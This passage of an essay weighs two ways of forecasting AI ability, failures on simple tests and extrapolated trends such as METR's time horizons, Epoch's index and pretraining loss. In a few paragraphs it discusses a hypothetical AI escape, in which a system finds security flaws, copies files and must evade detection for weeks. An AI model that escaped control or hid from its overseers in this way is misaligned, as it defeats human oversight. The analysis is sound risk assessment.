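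Test items must also stay out of the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of leakage for 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law. Ran and colleagues wrote 1,730 versions of their problems with new numbers, so that memorised answers would not help. They found no significant drop in accuracy, although their study could have missed a drop of about two points.

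Leaks mostly inflate scores, so they seldom explain a failure. But a developer's choice of training data matters a great deal. Rim and colleagues trained one model on stacks similar but not identical to those in their test, and its accuracy rose from 2.9% to 62.6%. Its original failure was real but reflected a lack of practice more than a permanent limit.

A test should also run the system under its best settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments in which an AI agent must work out the goal and the rules for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it keep notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Someone who saw only the lower score might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked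 several abilities.

### How many tries are enough?

The last step is to repeat the test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of repetition, which psychologists also use for questionnaires. Researchers can run the same prompt again, or change details that shouldn't matter, such as names. A model may answer consistently under one kind of repetition but not the other.

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on every try and the tries are independent. It then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives the highest success rate consistent with five straight failures at the usual 95% level, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. A system that fails all five tries may therefore still succeed about 45% of the time. It takes 59 straight failures to push the bound below 5%, and 299 to push it below 1%. Even a 1% success rate can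 be too high if the task is dangerous and an attacker can try a thousand times.

A system can pass a short test and still make errors. If it is right 97% of the time, its chance of getting five answers in a row right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The table shows how quickly small error rates add up when every answer must be right.

| Success rate on one try | 5 in a row | 20 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
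| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Treating a model's errors as independent is a strong assumption. Repeating questions will expose random errors, but if a model always fails the same 3% of questions and no others, it will answer each of the remaining 97% correctly five times in a row, and repeating a question will reveal nothing new. This is a good reason to vary the questions as well as repeat them.

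### Two tests from 2026

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests whether a model can keep looking back at a picture while it works out an answer, as people do without noticing. One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along the way. Another is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program draws the exact shapes, so the correct answer is certain, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene. The shapes are irregular and new each time, so a model can't describe the picture once in words and work from the description.

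The test has 17 tasks with five items each. Six leading models took it at their highest reasoning settings, without tools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per item. When the researchers withheld the pictures, GPT-5.5 solved 2 items, so the question text alone rarely reveals the answer.

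GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Each zero comes from only five attempts, so it proves little on its own. The total of nine successes in 85 attempts is far more informative. It is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 6% to 19%, and luck can't plausibly explain the gap between that and the human score. The way the models failed also supports the researchers' explanation. The models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more of them. On the path-following tasks that asked for an ordered list, they usually lost the path within the first two steps, and no attempt got a whole path right.

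Switching GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost per item. Tools helped much more. Claude Fable 5 solved 43 items instead of 3 when it could write and run its own image-analysis programs, though each item cost $7.63 and took about 14 minutes. It did not solve more partly because shadows and textures caused errors in the programs' output that the model could not detect. Whether the "system" can do these tasks therefore depends on whether that means the model alone or the model with its tools.

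The models in the study date from mid-2026 at the latest, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 10.6% figure should not be quoted as the current state of AI vision. A newer test gives some idea of what has changed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) describes 544 questions that are easy for people. One has a picture of several mugs of coffee, and the task is to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The team at Google tested 18 models and compared two kinds of score: the ceiling, which is the best a system can do on a kind of task, and the floor, which is the level it reaches every time.

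The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries per question family, they got at least one answer right in every family. But they got all four right in only 85.8% of families on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest-scoring model. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families with at least one right answer and the share with all four right ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

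Most of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from arithmetic rather than a hidden weakness. If each try has a 96% chance of success, four independent tries all succeed 85% of the time. At 98%, they all succeed 92% of the time. The best models' results were close to this. The strict score therefore mainly restates an error rate of 2% to 4% in a form that matters to someone who needs every answer to be right. For a model 80 points below its ceiling, the same arithmetic suggests frequent errors.

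Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found, though here the success rate was far higher and the pictures were easier.

Both this exam and HumanSightBench have a selection effect. Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would surprise people. HumanSightBench discards items that models already solve and does not specify which models it used for this. Such collections prove that AI gets some easy tasks wrong, but they can't show how often it fails on easy tasks in general, just as a collection of plane crashes can't show how dangerous flying is.

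### Does failing an easy task rule out harder ones?

Albright and colleagues write that if a model fails at small tasks, "it is difficult to trust it on larger tasks". This is sensible as a remark about reliability. If a long task consists of many small steps of the same kind and nobody checks them, the errors accumulate as in the table above. Supporters of testing first often need the stronger claim that a model that fails the easy task cannot do the harder one. That follows only if doing the harder task requires doing the easy one.

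People who can do a hard task can usually do the easier tasks it builds on. Children count before they multiply, so an adult who can't count is unlikely to be good at algebra. Spatial-IQ checks whether the same is true of AI models by asking both easier and harder questions about each picture. When people correctly answered the question about hidden objects, they had also correctly answered the easier questions it builds on 78.5% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 32.5%. Some of the models' correct answers were probably lucky, since the numbers are small. Still, the result suggests that models often reach an answer by a different method from people, or by no consistent method.

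In the same study, the researchers trained a model on only the total number of objects. It then gave the right total for 40% of the pictures but never the right number of layers. When asked about the parts, it mostly repeated the total. Rim and colleagues caution that this is partly because the model was trained to produce only totals, so it may not show how the model arrives at its answer.

Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude when leading models still miscounted coffee mugs. In the introduction to their exam, Kelly and colleagues cite his version of the broader generalised hypothesis in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Anthropic, in September 2026 dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last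 Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so the agents were putting a very long argument into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

None of this work requires tracing a rope through a photograph, and a checker can reject mistakes in it, which makes an unreliable system much more useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some intermediate step only once in 20 independent attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof, which a reliable checker can then identify. The 95 or so failures only use up computing time. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 100 attempts to believe. A system's ceiling therefore determines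 what it can achieve when checking is easy, while its floor matters more when checking is hard.

These examples show that a system can fail an easy task and still do harder ones, though an easy failure may still be part of a wider problem. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained, and affect many tasks. Others are confined to one field of use. In a robustness failure, a model can do the task, but a small change in wording makes it fail. Only the first kind gives much reason to expect failures elsewhere, and we can't tell from one wrong answer which kind it is. According to the paper, researchers usually start with a simple test that exposes a problem, then run larger evaluations to see how far it extends.

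Statistical evidence also suggests that AI abilities are correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined results for 96 model configurations, including some models at several reasoning settings, on 12 benchmarks covering academic knowledge, programming, long documents and office work. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all the others. The single weighted combination of the twelve scores that best captures the differences between models accounted for 79.4% of the variance. This seems to favour the idea that a weak result in one area is a warning about others.

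The finding is solid, but it concerns differences between models, whereas the inference from easy to hard concerns differences between tasks for the same model. Three models might score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 at tracing ropes. One factor would explain all of the variance, because the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, yet all three models would be good at mathematics and very bad at tracing ropes. Before the analysis, Zhu rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread, which is standard practice but removes all information about how hard each one is. None of the 12 benchmarks used pictures, because too few models had scores on the only candidate that did.

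The common factor partly reflects progress over time. A model's position on it was closely related to its release date, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A single number also left out a little information. When Zhu used the other results to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid work, three factors explained about 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a plain average. The three factors had this small advantage with the methods that predicted best, but the plain average did better with others.

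Some behaviour is only weakly related to general ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models about things they could not be expected to know, such as invented people and events after their training. The models were scored from 0 to 1 for admitting ignorance and stating their confidence accurately, and their scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Yet nearly all of them did almost perfectly on an easy control task, finding facts in a document they were given. The low scorers were therefore able to read and answer questions, but they tended to bluff when they didn't know the answer.

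### When a simple failure matters to a dangerous task

A failure on a simple test is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability being tested. In Yudkowsky's escape story, the AI reads code, finds security flaws and copies files, so a model's trouble with coffee mugs is almost irrelevant. That trouble matters far more to the fully automated economy that Richards and colleagues describe. A robot that can't count the boxes on a pallet or follow a cable to its socket will not keep a power station running. Such failures are decent evidence that AI systems still depend on people for physical work.

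The missing ability must also be hard to work around. Claude Fable 5 went from 3 items to 43 on ActiveVision just by writing programs. A criminal using AI can do better than any program by looking at the picture and telling the model what is in it. Simple visual failures therefore give more protection against an AI acting alone than against a person with AI help. Testing a model without tools or human help is the right way to isolate an ability, but it can seriously understate what the model can do with them.

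How much unreliability matters also depends on the consequences of a mistake. When breaking into a computer, as when searching for a proof, most attempts can fail and success is easy to recognise. If one attempt in ten works and nobody notices the others, 30 attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of about 96%, so unreliability offers little reassurance there. Staying hidden is different, because one slip may be enough to give the system away. A system with a 97% chance of avoiding detection on any given day has only a 40% chance of lasting a month. The kind of unreliability that Kelly and colleagues measure is therefore a real obstacle to long, secret plans, provided that someone is watching and acts on what they see. This obstacle shrinks as the error rate falls. If the daily chance of avoiding detection rises to 99.9%, the chance of lasting a month rises to 97%.

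All of this assumes that the danger comes from what an AI system succeeds in doing. When the risk is an accident caused by the system's mistakes, failing a simple test is a reason for more concern. If an army relied on a model to count the objects on a radar screen, a miscount would be dangerous. A high score on harder tests could add to the danger by making people more willing to put such a system in charge.

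## How does the argument from trends work?

A simple test measures a few systems at one moment. Supporters of the trend argument instead arrange the results of many systems by date and project the trend forward. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic of his sceptical writing who says that several measures of AI ability have grown exponentially in recent years, and that extrapolating them "suggests very short timelines", meaning a short wait for AI that transforms the world.

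1. Some measure of AI ability has grown at a steady rate for years.
2. The causes of that growth will last at least as long as the forecast covers.
3. The measure tracks an ability that matters outside the test.
4. Therefore people should expect abilities that AI lacks today by roughly the date when the measure reaches the level those abilities require.

The argument from a missing ability fails if the next system has that ability, and the trend argument is an attempt to predict when that will happen.

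### How METR measures a time horizon

Most versions of the argument start from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours. A program scores every answer.

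The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

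Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

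GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the models between them lie close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 166 to 240 days. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

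If the doubling time d is seven months, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 100-fold at the faster one.

The best public models in their study had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues had chosen one month of work, or 167 hours, as a level worth forecasting, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Getting from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. These would take nine and a half months at the faster rate, until about September 2027, and 18 months at the slower rate, until about June 2028.

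METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon, which people often misread, describes a task's difficulty, and that an AI agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person does. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

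### Two other series

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The research group Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model, linking the benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of increase roughly doubled around September 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

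During an 11-week visit to Anthropic, METR's staff examined the company's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the staff found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Another series of measurements doesn't use tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of three OpenAI models on the company's own computer code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical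 probability given to the token that came next rose from 37% for the first model to 47% for the last.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

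The trend line would also reach zero loss in under five years, which OpenAI thinks is impossible because nobody can predict code perfectly. The line must therefore flatten at some point, but nobody knows how low the loss can go. OpenAI expects that near that limit, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in ability.

The loss series also exposes a gap in the argument's last step, because a trend can predict when the loss will reach a given value but not which abilities will come with it. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post, expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The time horizon is easier to interpret, since a person can at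 least picture a week's programming.

### Has the growth been steady?

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly, slows and levels off. If a horizon starts at one hour and levels off at K hours, a standard S-shaped curve puts it at K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−n)) hours after n doubling times. The table compares steady doubling with two such curves, which level off at 1,000 hours (six months of full-time work) and 100 hours.

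| Doubling times elapsed | Steady doubling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After four doubling times, the forecasts are 16, 15.8 and 13.9 hours, which are too close to distinguish with present methods. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) mentions one model whose horizon METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours. Eight doubling times later, the highest forecast is more than 40 times the lowest.

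METR answers that the data show no slowdown, and that when an S-shaped curve is fitted to its early part, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to forecast with such a curve, but a weaker reason to believe there is no ceiling, because all three columns would also have shown no slowdown early on.

But a sceptic who expects growth to level off also has to say at what level. In the table, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours passes 500 hours only one doubling time later than steady doubling. At 3.6 months per doubling, that delay would hardly reassure anyone worried about what a 500-hour system could do. The objection supports the test-first view only if the ceiling is below the level the feared ability requires, and fitting a curve to today's data can't show whether it is.

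The argument also assumes a steady rate of growth, but the rate has changed over time and differs between sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days overall, 143 days for the models of 2024, and around 70 days on a different programming benchmark, where the human timings were less reliable. Anyone who extrapolates must choose between these rates, and over more than a few years that choice affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

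METR has had to change the tasks as well. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so few were left that the best models would fail. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated growth became much faster. By May 2026 METR was warning that even this larger set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having people attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks twice each would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

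Kwa and colleagues have a reasonable defence of relying on the trend. If a set of tasks happens to be easy for AI, it raises every model's horizon, so the slope of the line is more trustworthy than any point on it. This holds as long as all the models face the same tasks. If harder tasks are added partway through, they may cause part of a change in slope.

The index raises a similar question about what counts as one trend. nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up about twofold only in late 2025. On this reading, each company had a single burst of faster progress when it scaled up reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever works. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways and found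 that a one-off jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. That rate is still within METR's interval, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to expect a further speed-up.

### Will the causes last?

A trend is only as dependable as its cause. For years, the usual explanation for AI progress was computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If computing power were the whole explanation, forecasters could predict progress by counting chips and power stations.

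In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, instead attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting ability out of the same computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the best of their time, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because people need it to find better methods.

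Because progress also comes from better methods, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow it less than a simple count of computers suggests. But better methods are harder to forecast than chip plants, which take years to build and which outsiders can watch going up. Companies often keep their methods secret, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and nobody can know what new ideas next year will bring.

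Some of the recent fast progress could come from causes that will soon end. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that companies had been spending far more on pretraining than on reinforcement learning, and that progress sped up as spending on reinforcement learning caught up. The extra growth would stop once spending on the two was similar, leaving progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, although Kinniment and colleagues still found fast growth in November 2026.

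gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a similar explanation for the fall in loss. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. gw does not claim to know this, but thinks analysts should have to rule it out first. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only in small part to automation, though AI has contributed significantly to the design of its newest models.

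METR's visit to Anthropic produced some evidence that current trends will persist. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It also estimated, very roughly, that the use of AI in research accounted for 80% of the current acceleration. But METR had little confidence in its conclusion about obstacles because its understanding of them had changed several times during the visit. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

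### Does the measure track anything that matters?

METR chose tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tasks involves dealing with other agents, few limit the resources available, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these differences, we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. He also criticises the sample of people who set the human times as small and biased towards the researchers' peers.

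The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed doing it. In a small test on real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the same task can count as two hours of work or as ten minutes. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the staff's times would have predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore describes what a capable newcomer could do in two hours.

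In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to using human time to measure how hard a task is for a machine. Counting coffee mugs is evidence for his objection, since people do it in seconds and leading models sometimes fail. METR accepts that horizons vary between kinds of work, and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and reports similar exponential growth from very different starting points. So LeCun may be right that self-driving cars lag behind, but that doesn't show they have stopped improving.

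The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular task of the stated length may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at 99%, but can't check this without many more very short tasks.

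Open-ended work is a harder problem for the argument, because training works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of its four measures, and those three mostly covered programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the more open-ended tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

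Companies now publish some results from real work, such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers research tasks inside the company. In October 2026, agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly three hours or less, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

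Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening every month. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But the same OpenAI report also shows fast growth at lower success rates. In March agents completed 23% of the two- to four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the horizon on real work at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Both findings may be right, if the length of tasks agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length of tasks they can complete reliably.

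Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Better tasks would not solve this problem. A higher score probably means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% would change the world, while going from 50% to 51% would matter far less. If Lewis is right, the claim that ability itself is growing exponentially has no clear meaning. Forecasters can still predict when a model will complete a certain task, and the argument's conclusion requires only that kind of prediction.

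### What defenders can reply

Kwa and colleagues point out that a large error in the measured level hardly changes the forecast. If METR's tasks overstate the horizon on real work tenfold, the gap is 3.3 doublings. The horizon on real work would then reach any given length 12 months after the benchmark does if it doubles every 3.6 months, or 23 months after if it doubles every seven. Many objections about artificial tasks, unrepresentative people and low standards of success therefore justify moving the forecast date by a year or two. They matter more if the gap keeps growing, which is why Naam's claim about reliability is more damaging than his claim about the present level.

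Defenders also appeal to agreement between different measures. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that confidence should rise when independent trend lines converge and fall when they diverge. The time horizon, the index and the loss have all recently shown faster progress. They rest on different calculations, so an error in the human timings used for the time horizon, for example, could not have lowered OpenAI's loss.

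The three measures agree less closely than they seem to. thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and reasoning. The loss would have been a badly misleading measure of progress in those years. All three measures are also biased towards software. METR's tasks are mostly programming, OpenAI measured its loss on code, and the index draws on benchmarks that a program can grade. None of them would reveal much about a model's judgement or its skill with people. Models could be improving quickly at maths and programming but slowly in other abilities.

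Still, the mismatch in timing gives the defenders evidence for continued growth, though not for any exact doubling time. When pretraining stalled, another method took over, and pretraining picked up again once that method had matured. A trend with several possible causes can continue even if one of them fails.

### From ability to catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of AI ability would not be enough to predict disaster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also expects that AI systems that had gone through a cycle of improving themselves could easily overpower humanity. The trends are evidence about how fast abilities are growing. To conclude that AI could overpower humanity, one also has to assume that this growth continues far beyond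 any existing data and that the resulting abilities would be enough to win a conflict with humans. None of these measures covers propensity, which is whether the systems would start such a conflict.

An ability also takes time to have effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is used in widespread products, and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity. Software spreads much faster, and the RAND report warns that dangerous abilities can matter before they are in general use. A long delay before AI changes the labour market would therefore offer little protection against an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

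Nobody has established how long a horizon an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completes month-long tasks half the time. The trend is most informative about steps that resemble METR's tasks. One such step in Yudkowsky's escape story is finding security flaws, which is software work with a clear test of success. The trend is much less informative about the weeks of hiding that follow, when other agents are looking for the system and one mistake can expose it.

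## Which has predicted AI better, claimed limits or trends?

Both arguments rest on forecasts of when AI will gain the abilities it lacks. People have made such forecasts for decades, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Both sides should be judged by whether their checkable, dated claims came true on time.

The date matters because undated claims bias the record. Events can disprove a claim that AI will never do a certain thing, but they can't prove it. The reverse is true of a claim that AI will do it one day. Among undated claims, the people who claimed limits will therefore look worse every year and the people who forecast progress will look better, even if neither group knows anything.

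Selective memory makes this worse, because people mock the claimed limits that AI has passed, celebrate the forecasts that came true by luck, and forget the rest. Suppose 1,000 people each make a forecast that has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 will be right. If those 50 try again at the same odds, two or three will be right twice by chance, and anyone who heard only about them would think they had a reliable method.

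A complete record of predictions helps show how often forecasters are right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By its own count, its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But its writers choose what to predict and grade themselves, and a 48% hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that collected forecasts in advance, and notes that few people who call AI progress fast specify how fast it was or whether anyone predicted it. Most of the famous cases don't come from complete lists like these, so they are better evidence of how forecasts go wrong than of how often they do.

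### Limits with a deadline

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, and was quite confident that the best score would not rise from 50 or 60% to 80 or 90%, whatever technique people used.

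A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small," "it" is the suitcase. Guessing gets half right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2011 because it seemed to require common sense, and that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original 285 examples was 57.1%, in 2018, and that the score reached 90.1% a year later. Yudkowsky mentions an earlier result of up to 70%, presumably on a different set of questions.

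When Yudkowsky published his account, the prediction had about a year left to run, so its deadline was around late 2018. It seems to have held until then and failed within about a year. Quoting it as a broken limit is a little unfair to the panellist, who predicted only two years ahead. But anyone who had relied on it to plan five years ahead would have been badly misled. The dishwasher claim also seems to have held for its two years, and LeCun was still using the same chore as an example long afterwards. That claim was vaguer, though, because nobody had specified the kitchen or how many plates the robot had to handle.

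A bet that Scott Alexander made in June 2022 had much clearer terms. Image generators of the time drew the right objects but combined them wrongly, for instance putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the generators failed because they lacked an internal model of the world, and that a true fix might be as hard as building AI that can do everything. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

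| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge's chief |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern, the judge named in the bet |

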